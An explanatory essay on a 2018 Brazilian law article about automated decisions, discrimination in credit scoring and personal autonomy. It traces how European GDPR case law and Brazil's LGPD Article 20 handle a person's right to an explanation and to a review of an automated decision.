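# Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade (2018) on artificial intelligence, ethics and personal autonomy

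## The article, its authors and the argument in outline

*Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* ("Preliminary considerations on artificial intelligence ...") is a 17-page article by the legal scholars Danilo Doneda, Laura Schertel Mendes, Carlos Affonso Souza and Norberto Andrade. They wrote it by invitation for *Pensar*, a law journal from Fortaleza in north-eastern Brazil, which published it in volume 23, number 4 (October to December 2018). The article is about how people are affected when software decides, or helps to decide, whether they get a loan, a job or a public service. The authors argue that such decisions can harm a person's autonomy, personality and equality. They think data protection law helps but does not go far enough, and that ethics should be used alongside the law to address the remaining problems.

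### The authors

Three of the four authors taught at Brazilian universities. Doneda was a visiting professor of law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and had coordinated market studies at the National Consumer Secretariat, part of the Ministry of Justice. Mendes taught civil law at the University of Brasília and directed the Centre for Law, Internet and Society at IDP, a law school in the capital. Souza was a professor at UERJ and director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro.

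Andrade worked for Facebook as a specialist in privacy and public policy, and taught data ethics at IE Law School in Spain. According to his IE Law School profile, *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*, he worked for the company, now Meta, from 2016 to 2023 and served as its Director of AI Policy. His post is somewhat relevant to the article's last part, which recommends that companies adopt their own ethical frameworks, because that recommendation applied to his employer at the time. The title page names his employer. The four signed the text jointly and did not mark who wrote which part, so his post is a reason to read those pages carefully but is not evidence of who shaped them.

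Doneda had worked on the subject the longest. Gustavo Tepedino, in *Danilo Doneda, jurista exemplar, o amigo inesquecível* (2023), recalls supervising his doctorate at UERJ and encouraging him to do the research in Italy in the early 2000s, when data protection seemed remote from Brazilian life. Doneda lived there for six years. Stefano Rodotà, the jurist who then headed Italy's data protection authority, let him use its new library, where he was the only reader for months. The thesis became a book in 2006, *Da Privacidade à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* ("From privacy to the protection of personal data"), which IDP's *Nota de Pesar* (2022) ranks among the most complete Brazilian works on the topic.

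Doneda worked at the consumer secretariat on a data protection bill, which Brazil first put to public consultation in 2010. Tepedino names him as the main author of the draft behind the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018. OAB SP, the São Paulo section of the Brazilian bar, credits him with coordinating that draft.

Doneda and Mendes worked together again in 2022 on the Commission of Jurists, which drafted an AI bill for Brazil's Senate. Mendes was its rapporteur, and Doneda coordinated one of its five working groups. He missed the meeting of 1 December 2022, at which she presented the report, because of illness. In the transcript (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022), she thanks him for teaching the others always to put the human being first. He died on 4 December, aged 52. When the commission delivered its report two days later, another member, Bruno Bioni,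 read out what Doneda had said at the commission's opening in March, as recorded in the minutes (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Doneda wanted the commission to stress the central place of the human element and to find rules that would encourage the adoption of AI while reducing its risks, and the 2018 article has the same two aims.

### Automated decisions and personality rights

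An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, from data about that person. It usually starts with a prediction. Doneda and colleagues follow the legal scholar Tal Zarsky in treating prediction as an important function of AI. They separate predictions about the world, such as where the Zika virus will spread or who will win the World Cup, from predictions about an individual, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a customer can pay. They are concerned only with the second kind, because a bank, an employer or a public agency can act on it. Lenders and insurers had long made decisions this way, using credit scores, and so had governments. Drawing on the American scholar Danielle Citron, the authors mention automated government decisions about which companies receive licences, which children receive medical assistance and which passengers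 may board a flight.

Such software may follow fixed rules or learn from data. If a lender uses fixed rules, a programmer writes the criteria, for instance to refuse anyone who earns less than a set sum or has an unpaid debt. Anyone who can read the rules can see why an applicant was refused. If the lender uses a learning system, its engineers supply records of past borrowers, including who repaid and who defaulted. The algorithm works out which features went together with default and how much each should count, then scores new applicants. Because the criteria come from the records, they carry over any mistakes or old prejudices in them. The lender itself may struggle to explain a particular refusal.

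The authors discuss a harm that is partly economic, but they describe it in terms of Brazilian civil law, particularly personality rights, which protect the person as such and cover name, image, honour and privacy, among other things. Doneda (2005), in *Os direitos da personalidade no Código Civil*, explains how these rights entered the Civil Code of 2002, the first Brazilian code to give them a chapter. The 1916 code had left them out, partly because jurists were still divided over a conceptual problem when it was drafted. A right normally has a holder and an object, and with personality rights the person seemed to be both.

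The chapter has eleven articles. Two deal with the nature and protection of personality rights in general, and the other nine cover bodily and mental integrity, name and pseudonym, image, and privacy. The holder of such a right cannot transfer or renounce it, which sets it apart from ownership of a house or a car. Courts can order an offender to stop as well as to pay damages. Orders to stop matter most for privacy, where, as Doneda points out, damage can be very hard to prove even when the wrong is obvious.

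Doneda did not regard the list as closed. Following Tepedino, he read Brazil's constitution, which makes human dignity a foundation of the republic, as containing a general clause that protects personality whenever any aspect of it is at stake. On that reading, the code does not have to mention algorithms for the protection to apply. If a company acts on a false picture of someone, and the picture affects both the person's self-image and how others judge them, the wrong can count as an injury to personality. Doneda was also already arguing that technological change called for new instruments of protection, such as the European Union's data protection authorities.

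Personal autonomy means a person's freedom to act and to make their own economic and life choices. An organisation can restrict this freedom by withholding an opportunity based on a prediction, even if it forbids nothing.

### From doing more to deciding

The authors open the article by claiming that, up to a certain point, one could describe technology's effects on the law of the person in terms of quantity. Machines let people do more of what they already did. They could send more information to more people, perform more calculations than legions of mathematicians could, and capture more images. However large these effects were, they amounted to greater force or efficiency, which one could generally measure.

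They argue that AI breaks with this pattern because it automates decisions in complex situations, taking over tasks that people had considered human prerogatives. The change therefore affects the relationship between people and technology, and measures of speed or volume no longer capture it. People began to see computers as capable, to some degree, of something comparable to autonomous human action.

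People speculated about artificial intelligence long before it was practical. The authors recall Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story, and the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which they treat as the founding of the field. Much of the vocabulary of today's debate dates from those decades. They attribute the slow practical progress to weak computers and the limits of the early methods, and admit that this is a simplification. Faster machines and far larger stores of data then made it possible to build systems that no longer relied wholly or mainly on fixed rules.

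The contrast is somewhat too sharp. Credit scoring and government agencies already used automated decisions about people before the recent advances in machine learning, and the authors describe both uses as long established. Cheaper computing then made these decisions more common, which is the same quantitative change that the opening attributes to older technology. Learning systems mainly changed where the criteria come from. The claim is still useful in the article because it explains why the authors ask how decisions affect the person they are about, as well as whether they are accurate or efficient.

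### The argument in outline

The authors begin with automated decisions, which can misrepresent people, deprive them of opportunities and treat similar people unequally, sometimes through unintended discrimination. They consider data protection useful here and call for an agenda of ethical principles that goes beyond privacy rules. They then turn to robots and ask whether the law should grant an intelligent machine legal personality. Next they introduce data ethics, which Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo defined in 2016 as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems of data, algorithms and the practices around them. They use it to identify six risks of AI: reduced human control, evasion of human responsibility, devaluing of human skills, erosion of self-determination, malicious use, and prejudice. They credit all but prejudice to a 2018 article by G.-Z. Yang and colleagues in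 *Science Robotics*. They also describe benefits in health care, accessibility, farming and transport, and suggest that algorithms may help to correct human prejudice. Finally, they recommend corporate ethical frameworks, meaning values, procedures and review bodies that a company adopts to guide its use of data and algorithms beyond its legal duties.

The discussion of robots is rather separate from the rest of the article, and "autonomy" there refers to the machine. The authors adopt the American scholar Ryan Calo's more careful term, "emergent behaviour", for a robot's capacity to learn and adapt in ways its programmers did not foresee. Calo's other two distinguishing features of a robot are a body, which can do physical harm, and a social value, since people respond to robots differently from any other object. The authors contrast this with Jack Balkin's reply that people let a machine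 stand in for a person in a particular function, such as driving a car, but do not mistake it for a human.

Their test case is a resolution of February 2017 in which the European Parliament recommended considering a kind of "electronic personality" for robots. The idea was attractive because a robot with its own assets could compensate people it harmed. When a self-driving car injures someone, the victim may otherwise face a manufacturer, a programmer and an operator, each with a reason to blame the others. The law already grants personality to foundations, which are little more than a fund set aside for a purpose. The authors are still doubtful. They ask who would manage the robot's assets and whether broad insurance would serve the victim better. They also object that the European debate started from compensation and hardly considered what an intelligent robot is. On the human side, they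 ask whether an elderly or sick person might have a right not to be cared for by a robot.

### The date of the text and the place of ethics

The issue of *Pensar* is from the last quarter of 2018, but the research is older. The access dates in the reference list run from 13 June to 15 July 2018, while Brazil's data protection bill was going through the Senate. The bill's final wording, in Senado Federal's *Parecer nº 129, de 2018* (2018), is dated 10 July. The President signed it on 14 August as *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), the LGPD, whose first article lists the free development of personality among the law's aims.

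The article never discusses the LGPD, which is striking because its first author had done so much to bring that law about. Judging by the dates, the authors probably finished writing before the law was signed and did not revise the text afterwards. When they write about data protection rules, they refer to European legislation and, in general terms, to the laws of various countries. Their judgement that such rules do not suffice therefore applies to data protection as a field, not to the LGPD specifically.

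Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade present ethics as working alongside legislation rather than replacing it. In the introduction they describe it as a way of finding solutions that may later become statute where appropriate, and in the last part they call corporate frameworks a complement to law and regulation. In the conclusion they connect ethics with the civil law's protection of the person. They argue that ethics can give a quick and considered answer in situations that the law cannot yet regulate. They see a broad wish among scholars and regulators to keep a human being somewhere in the chain of decision, but concede that nobody can yet specify how or in which situations. For that task they look to the civil law, which they consider flexible enough to renew the protection of the person through new instruments.

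## How automated decisions limit a person's autonomy

Banks, employers and public agencies seldom meet the people they make decisions about. They know them through records such as payments, addresses and past contracts. Following the sociologist David Lyon, Doneda and colleagues argue that many organisations now know a person only through personal data, so these data determine which opportunities the person gets.

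### From a false picture to a lost opportunity

Suppose a register lists someone else's unpaid debt under a woman's name. A lender's software predicts that she will default, and the lender refuses her a loan. She looks unreliable to the lender, and perhaps to others who consult the same register, and she may come to think less of herself. Doneda et al. regard this as an injury to her moral integrity and therefore to her personality. The refusal also harms her autonomy, because she can't do what she would have done with the money, such as opening a shop or moving to another city. If a neighbour with the same income and payment history gets the loan, the lender has also treated like cases differently, which violates equality.

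These harms don't always occur together. An applicant who gets the same loan elsewhere keeps her freedom of choice, though the false entry still damages her name. A correct prediction can also limit a person's choices, which is more awkward for the argument. Doneda et al. call a restriction of autonomy undue when it follows from a mistaken representation, so much depends on what counts as a mistake. A wrongly recorded debt clearly does. It is harder to say what is mistaken when a lender infers from someone's real address that this person probably cannot pay.

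Doneda et al. (2018) rely here on the German public-law scholar Gabriele Britz. In *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit versus Generalisierung* ("Individual justice versus generalisation", 2008), she distinguishes two injuries to personality. A decision-maker may ascribe a bad trait to someone who lacks it, or may deprive people of the chance to present themselves, which can happen even if every entry in the file is correct.

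The 2018 article cites Britz's 2008 book several times, but the only book by Britz in its reference list is from 2007. The article cites page 15 for statistical discrimination and page 179 for the injury to personality, which are the pages where the 2008 book's chapters on those subjects begin. The omission looks like an editing slip, since the list also lacks works by Danielle Citron and Solon Barocas that the text cites.

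### Errors in data and models

Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade write, drawing on Barocas, that algorithms often discriminate without anyone intending it and without their users knowing. They dispute the common expectation that software is more objective than a loan officer or a recruiter.

One cause is the data, since a learning system inherits any prejudice in its records. The risk is especially high with sensitive data, such as race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Very large datasets also combine so many sources that nobody can easily check every entry. Doneda et al. cite the German scholar Benedikt Buchner's point that a seemingly incorruptible system then becomes rigid and leaves the person it has wronged without recourse.

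Data can also mislead through what they leave out, even if every record is accurate. On 12 May 2022 Doneda moderated a hearing on bias for the Commission of Jurists, where Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales described a Chilean system called Alerta Niñez (Senado Federal, *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The system uses records of families that receive social programmes to predict which children are at risk. Wealthy families do not appear in those records, so it cannot flag their children, and the state's extra attention falls on groups the state has long kept at the margins.

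The model itself may also be weak, since its designers may have accurate data and still infer a relationship that has little scientific support. Doneda et al. class both this and wrongly recorded data as discrimination through statistical error.

### Injustice by generalisation

Better data and sounder models would not remove the problem of statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to the probable traits of a group to which they are assigned. Decision-makers do this when the trait they care about is hard to observe but tends to occur with one that is easier to observe. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow made the concept known in the early 1970s.

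Britz's main example is a rule that bars commercial pilots from flying at 65. The rule uses age as a proxy for declining physical fitness, so a fully fit pilot above the limit has to stop while an equally fit younger colleague carries on. Britz calls this wrong *Generalisierungsunrecht*, or injustice by generalisation. The rule may well be statistically correct for the group, so accuracy figures for the whole group do not address the complaint.

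Doneda and colleagues apply the idea to credit, using the example of a person who lives in a district that lenders consider poor but who earns more than the neighbours. If the model gives great weight to the address, the lender treats this person like the neighbours rather than like other people with the same income.

The numbers in this example are invented because the paper gives none. A lender refuses any group in which more than 10% of applicants would default. Of 1,000 applicants from one district, 200 would default.

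| Invented example | Applicants | Would default | Default rate | Decision using address only | Decision using address and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid residents | 100 | 4 | 4% | Refuse | Accept |
| Other residents | 900 | 196 | 21.8% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | Refuse | – |

Using only the address, the lender refuses all 100 better-paid residents, 96 of them wrongly. Once the model also uses income, all 100 get loans, including the four who will default. But 704 of the other 900 residents would also have repaid, and the lender still refuses them all. More information makes the groups smaller and reduces the number of mistakes, but it leaves some people in a group that does not resemble them. It also requires applicants to disclose more about themselves, so fairness to the individual conflicts with privacy. Doneda et al. do not discuss this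 conflict, although it matters to their argument, which relies partly on data protection.

Judging people by statistical estimates doesn't require a computer, as the age limit for pilots shows. *Differences that make a difference* therefore locates the ethical problem in inappropriate discrimination based on such estimates in general, rather than in the algorithmic side of profiling. That seems right about the basic wrong, but software extends its reach, because a lender can sort millions of applicants by hundreds of traits, including many that no loan officer would have thought to ask about.

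### Proxies

Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a seemingly harmless fact that stands in for a protected trait. An address, for example, can stand in for race as well as for income. Doneda et al. (2018) illustrate proxy discrimination with a 2015 *Financial Times* report about Kevin, a successful Black American businessman. His credit card company wrote to him that it had cut his limit from $10,800 to $3,800. According to the letter, he had recently shopped in many places whose customers had poor credit histories.

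The company plainly judged the man by other people's payment records, which is injustice by generalisation. The authors conclude that racial data certainly entered the decision indirectly, but the facts they report do not establish this. Whether the shops also served as a proxy for race depends on who else shopped there, which the article does not report.

The case shows why a company cannot prevent discrimination just by deleting race from its data. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls that approach "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as still dominant, despite its limitations. He proposes separating the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. The distinction is useful here because a card company could apply its rule about shops in the same way to every customer and still give Black customers lower credit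 limits on average.

### Secret criteria and correlation without cause

Kevin could object because the letter told him the reason, but often people aren't told. Doneda et al. (2018) point out that the workings of such systems can be unclear to regulators as well as to the people affected. Establishing discrimination requires knowing which data or which statistical method the company used, and companies may protect both as trade secrets.

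The criteria may also have no sensible connection with the decision. In *The General Equal Treatment Act and the Protection against Discrimination*, a legal opinion for Germany's anti-discrimination agency, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh describe the main task of these systems as finding large numbers of correlations. With enough data, some correlations will turn up between almost any two things. Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade worry that an organisation could then base a decision about a person on an arbitrary fact and justify it only by the correlation.

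Doneda et al. give the example of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. According to them, it lowered the scores of consumers who asked to see their own data, because people who checked their scores more often had also defaulted more often. The objection is that SCHUFA penalized people for exercising a legal right. That objection holds even if the correlation was real, and a more accurate model would not have answered it.

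Doneda and colleagues add that Germany's legislature specifically banned the practice when it reformed the federal data protection law in 2009. They cite Buchner's 2006 book for this. The book can document the practice, but not a ban passed three years later, so the article has no source for the ban.

SCHUFA still draws complaints about secrecy. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all of Germany's adults, and recently introduced a new score. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) examined case reports from advice centres between March and May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), consumers describe ratings that fell under the new system although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts received a score of 695, which he considered damaging. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal features of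 being young, such as a short contract history, as signs of risk. Some who asked for reasons got only general explanations. One consumer could correct the record of how long he had lived at his address only by paying for an official certificate. His situation is close to the helplessness that Buchner described twenty years earlier.

These cases are better evidence of the score's opacity than of its accuracy, since people who sought an explanation failed to get one. They do not prove that the score predicts badly, because a low rating for a 22-year-old may be right on average. They are also especially striking cases, so they cannot show how common such problems are.

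### Human control and self-determination

After discussing decisions that organisations make about people, Doneda and colleagues turn to the effects on human judgement, using risks described by Yang and colleagues. People may hand over important tasks that should, in some circumstances, stay at least partly under human supervision. Someone can supervise a system "in the loop", by monitoring it while it works, or afterwards, by correcting errors and damage.

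An algorithm determined who received Brazil's emergency aid in 2020 and 2021, and no official reviewed its decisions, according to research by InternetLab that Venturini presented to the Senado Federal hearing. Applicants had no administrative appeal, so the disputes overloaded the courts. The researchers found that outdated databases, registration errors, missing documents, lack of internet access and limited access to justice excluded people. A prediction or a faulty record could deprive someone of basic income in a pandemic, a far more serious loss of autonomy than a reduced card limit.

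Several of the other risks follow from the loss of control. When a long chain of designers, suppliers and users is involved, each can blame the system for a failure. Skills may also decline. If few specialists can diagnose cancer unaided some decades from now, hospitals will be badly prepared for a malfunction or an attack. Doneda et al. recommend treating people as ends in themselves to counter malicious use, which may guide a conscientious developer but is unlikely to stop a criminal. The risk of prejudice arises when models are trained on data that barely includes minorities.

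The erosion of self-determination is the risk most important to the article's theme. AI may lead people to change their behaviour, in ways nobody planned or wanted, to suit the routines that make automation easier. The authors also mention nudging, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for arranging choices so that people behave predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. They ask that prediction and nudging support human dignity, even where the influence is unintentional.

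The complaints about the new SCHUFA score show how such an influence can work. Some consumers told advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before changing providers or signing contracts. Others believed they had lost points by moving home or switching to a cheaper bank or electricity tariff. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on how the score treats contract changes. Because a lower score can make credit more expensive or unavailable, this pressure is an economic incentive rather than a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. It still fits the broader worry about people adapting to automated routines. The score restricts consumers' choices before any lender has refused them credit, and it can do so even if they are wrong about how it works.

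People may also give up decisions willingly. In *Impactos da Inteligência Artificial*, Silva, Silva and Silva (2026) call this the "algorithmisation of autonomy". People come to depend on intelligent systems because they are convenient, and this limits their control over their own actions. Silva, Silva and Silva contrast them with people who use such systems but keep the leading role. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often either happens, but it identifies a gap in the 2018 argument, which mostly concerns people who have no say in a decision. Someone who gladly lets software choose has consented, at least at first, so the language of wrongful refusal does not fit that case well.

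### Whether algorithms can reduce prejudice

Doneda et al. do not think human decisions are generally safer. They cite Bo Cowgill's 2017 study of résumé screening as evidence that algorithms can improve the selection of job candidates, particularly on soft skills and other qualities that are hard to measure, where individual prejudice can easily sway a decision. They also cite Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's 2017 study of advertisements for careers in science and technology. Competition among advertisers makes young women more expensive to reach, which can produce a gender difference in who sees an advertisement. Doneda et al. think developers can correct such effects when building and evaluating an algorithm.

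The advertising case only partly supports Doneda and his co-authors. It shows a bias with an identifiable cause, which is easier to fix than a recruiter's unspoken dislike. But someone has to look for that cause, and a search for prejudiced training data would have missed it, because it was the price of advertising. The evidence from Brazil's emergency aid programme is equally mixed. Venturini acknowledged that the programme got money to a large part of the population during the pandemic, and in the same statement described the people its automated checks had excluded. Automation may therefore help many people while leaving those it fails less able to complain. When he opened the hearing, Doneda repeated the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral, which he and his co-authors had quoted in their 2018 conclusion.

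### Robots, legal personality and liability

Emergent behaviour makes it difficult to assign liability for robots, because a victim will struggle to blame a programmer for something the programmer could not foresee. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament proposed compulsory registration, insurance and electronic personality. Doneda et al. leaned towards insurance.

Negri (2020), in *Robôs como pessoas*, cites their article and goes further. He argues that the proposal to give AI systems legal personality confuses liability with personhood, and could hide the people responsible and shift the risk to third parties. Limited companies already do this to some extent. A bank can renegotiate its risk with a company, but the victims of a mining disaster cannot. He also argues that a compensation fund does not require a new legal person. In October 2020 the European Parliament dropped the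 idea, stating in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems did not need legal personality.

On 13 May 2022, Doneda moderated the Commission of Jurists' panel on liability, which discussed human and corporate responsibility. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Anderson Schreiber called AI an instrument, however autonomous, and opposed a single liability regime for all its uses, just as nobody would want one for every medical technique. Caitlin Mulholland favoured strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, because victims could rarely prove fault in an opaque system. She also mentioned compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and segregated assets, any of which could compensate a victim without giving the robot legal personhood.

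## Data protection law as a starting point

Data protection law governs the records that lenders and other organisations use to make predictions about people. It limits what personal data an organisation may collect and how it may use that data, and gives people rights to see and correct their records. It also regulated automated decisions decades before any legislature passed a law on AI, so it was a sensible starting point for the paper.

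Doneda and colleagues present the legal rule on automated decisions as a response to the link between recent AI and the growing supply of data, but the dates don't quite fit. Their example is the European Union's data protection directive of 1995, and France had adopted a similar rule in 1978, long before lenders trained models on large datasets. The older origin helps their case because the rule depends on the part software plays in a decision, not on the technique, so it covers both software that follows fixed rules and systems that learn.

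### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that affected a person legally or significantly and rested solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by statute, provided the person's interests had some protection, such as a chance to state their point of view.

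The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state, replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. Doneda et al. cite only the directive for the rule on solely automated decisions, but this matters little because Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the same structure. An organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

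Doneda et al. call for transparency and individual control. They want people to be able to take part in the decision process and to have the data that go into the algorithm corrected and updated. On paper, the GDPR offers all of this, including rights to correct inaccurate data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Yet they conclude that regulating the flow of information can help but is not enough, and that one must go beyond privacy rules. They don't go through the legal provisions to show where protection ends. Later cases and legislation allow a closer look at those limits.

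### Two European judgments on credit scores

The leading case concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

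The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise the bureau would not have to explain a calculation it understood, and the lender, which did have to explain it, would usually lack the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to determine whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

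The next judgment, of 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost €10 a month. The operator turned the customer down because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell a customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

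Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right of access case by case. National law can't always put trade secrecy above that right.

These rulings resolve much of the 2018 article's complaint about secrecy, at least in Europe, but they do less to restrict the criteria used in decisions. A rejected applicant may learn that a better address would have secured the loan, but a right to an explanation does not require the lender to ignore addresses.

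### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would list the cases in which organisations may use solely automated decisions. It would also let them treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change matters for loans, because a bank employee can nearly always assess them.

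AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) likewise argued that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objections seem to have had some effect on the member states. By March 2026, their draft compromise no longer contained the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

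The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes how the position deals with the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. For now, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

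### Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD

Brazil took a different approach in Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets a person request the review of a decision that rests solely on automated processing of personal data and affects their interests. The article does not prohibit such decisions. The right to review expressly covers decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. Almada and Maranhão, in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Brazil*, argue that these rules are structured differently from the European ones, and the comparison does not favour Europe on every point.

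| | GDPR | LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, but open to review on request |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Any effect on the person's interests |
| Human involvement | A right where the decision relies on contract or consent | No guarantee |
| Explanation | Meaningful information about the logic | Clear and adequate information about criteria and procedures |
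| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them against access | The company may withhold information; the authority may then audit for discrimination |

The version of the LGPD that the President signed in August 2018 guaranteed a human reviewer. A provisional measure of 27 December 2018 removed the words "by a natural person". In 2019 Congress tried to restore a version of the guarantee, leaving the details to the data protection authority, which was to consider the size of the company and the volume of data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July. He argued in the veto message that compulsory human review would make the business plans of many companies unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. The LGPD took effect only in September 2020, so no Brazilian was ever able to use the original right.

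The 2018 article left open which features of an automated process may call for human involvement. Doneda and Miriam Wimmer later investigated this question in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (Wimmer and Doneda, 2021).

Data protection has since become a constitutional right. The Supreme Court recognised it in May 2020, when it blocked a measure that would have required phone companies to give their subscribers' data to the national statistics institute. Constitutional Amendment 115 of February 2022 then added the right to the list of fundamental rights. The amendment guarantees it "under the terms of the law", so it does not restore the requirement for a human reviewer. But it gives lawyers a stronger basis for arguing that a review must be more than a formality.

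### A refused applicant under Article 20

The person in the earlier example lives in a poor district but earns more than her neighbours. In this version, her file also lists someone else's unpaid debt, and a Brazilian lender's software refuses her a loan.

She can start by asking for her data. The LGPD gives the lender 15 days to provide a full statement, and she can require it to correct the false debt. The law deals fairly well with this kind of mistake. If the debt caused the refusal, a new calculation may get her the loan.

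If the software refuses her again because of her address, she can ask about the criteria and procedures, and the lender must answer clearly. But Article 20 does not specify whether the lender must explain her own refusal or only how the model works in general. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on federal statutes, held that consumers may ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from, but it treated the formula as a business secret. So she can probably find out that the lender used her address, but not how much it counted.

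She can also request a review, which the lender has to conduct but may carry out with the same software. Article 20 sets no deadline for the result and no standard for a proper review. If the model worked as intended, it will refuse her again. Her complaint is injustice by generalisation, and the right to review lets her challenge the result but gives her no say over the criteria. A human reviewer might notice that her income makes her atypical, but might equally confirm that the software applied the rule correctly.

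If the lender cites trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the lender for discrimination, but it does not have to, and an audit would not necessarily settle her case. The LGPD also forbids processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. That wording fits deliberate exclusion better than the unintended exclusion that worried Doneda and his co-authors. She can still complain to the authority or sue.

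The lender could avoid Article 20 by having an employee approve each recommendation, since the decision would then arguably not be solely automated. The applicant could reasonably reply that Article 20 expressly covers decisions that define a credit profile, so the score itself may qualify even if an employee signs the refusal. The SCHUFA judgment reached a similar result in Europe without such explicit wording.

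### What the Brazilian authority has done

Freire, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Implicações do uso de inteligência artificial à proteção de dados pessoais*, warn that the rights to explanation and review may not work in practice without clear definitions. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, is responsible for supplying those definitions. In a technical note, it described regulating Article 20 as its legal duty (ANPD, 2025).

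The ANPD has made slow progress. It opened a project on AI and Article 20 in May 2024 and called for public comments that November. According to Machado and Vieira (2026), in *Balanço Agenda Regulatória*, its staff were still drafting a text on 30 June 2026. The ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória* for 2027 and 2028 now lists the review of automated decisions separately. It schedules an impact study for the first half of 2028 and a public consultation for the second half, but gives no date for a final rule. On that schedule, the final rule would come in 2029 at the earliest, more than ten years after the LGPD became law.

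A broader regulation on data subjects' rights, which also covers Article 20, may help the refused applicant sooner. It is due for final approval in the first half of 2027 and should standardise procedures and deadlines, but in mid-2026 the ANPD's board had not yet decided whether to put the draft out for consultation.

ANPD (2026) mentions credit, recruitment, insurance, welfare benefits and priority in health care when explaining its plans. It also raises the two obstacles that the 2018 article identified, opaque models and trade secrets. Under the agenda, the agency would set criteria for when to require human intervention, a question the veto had seemed to settle. Companies could well argue that a regulator may not impose by rule what the President and Congress removed from the statute.

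New responsibilities probably explain part of the delay. A law of February 2026 made the ANPD a full regulatory agency, and the agency also has to enforce new rules on children's online safety and on internet platforms. It had completed one of the 19 initiatives in its current agenda when it drew up the next agenda.

The agency has moved faster in individual cases. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, and it lifted the order at the end of August after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. AI is one of the four enforcement priorities that ANPD (2025) proposed for 2026 and 2027. The courts have begun to apply Article 20 without waiting for a regulation. In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice held that a driver removed from a ride-hailing platform can request a review, although the platform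 may suspend the driver first if the conduct was serious.

### How much of AI governance it can carry

Those who want to regulate AI mainly through data protection law can cite the Meta order. The ANPD did not need an AI statute because it already had the power to act, under principles that apply to training a model as well as using it. Its original AI project was similarly broad, covering legal grounds for using data, individual rights and good governance. Businesses have pushed for a narrower role. In an agenda from ABES (2025), the Brazilian software companies' association, a business forum asks the ANPD to confine itself to provisions of the LGPD that cannot operate without its action, so that its rules do not overlap with those of other regulators or a future AI law.

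Sceptics object that an organisation can escape the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off as a formality. Better drafting or interpretation of the rules can prevent much of this. European data protection authorities already require the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and under the SCHUFA judgment the rules also cover scores that a lender follows closely. Brazil could adopt both ideas through regulation.

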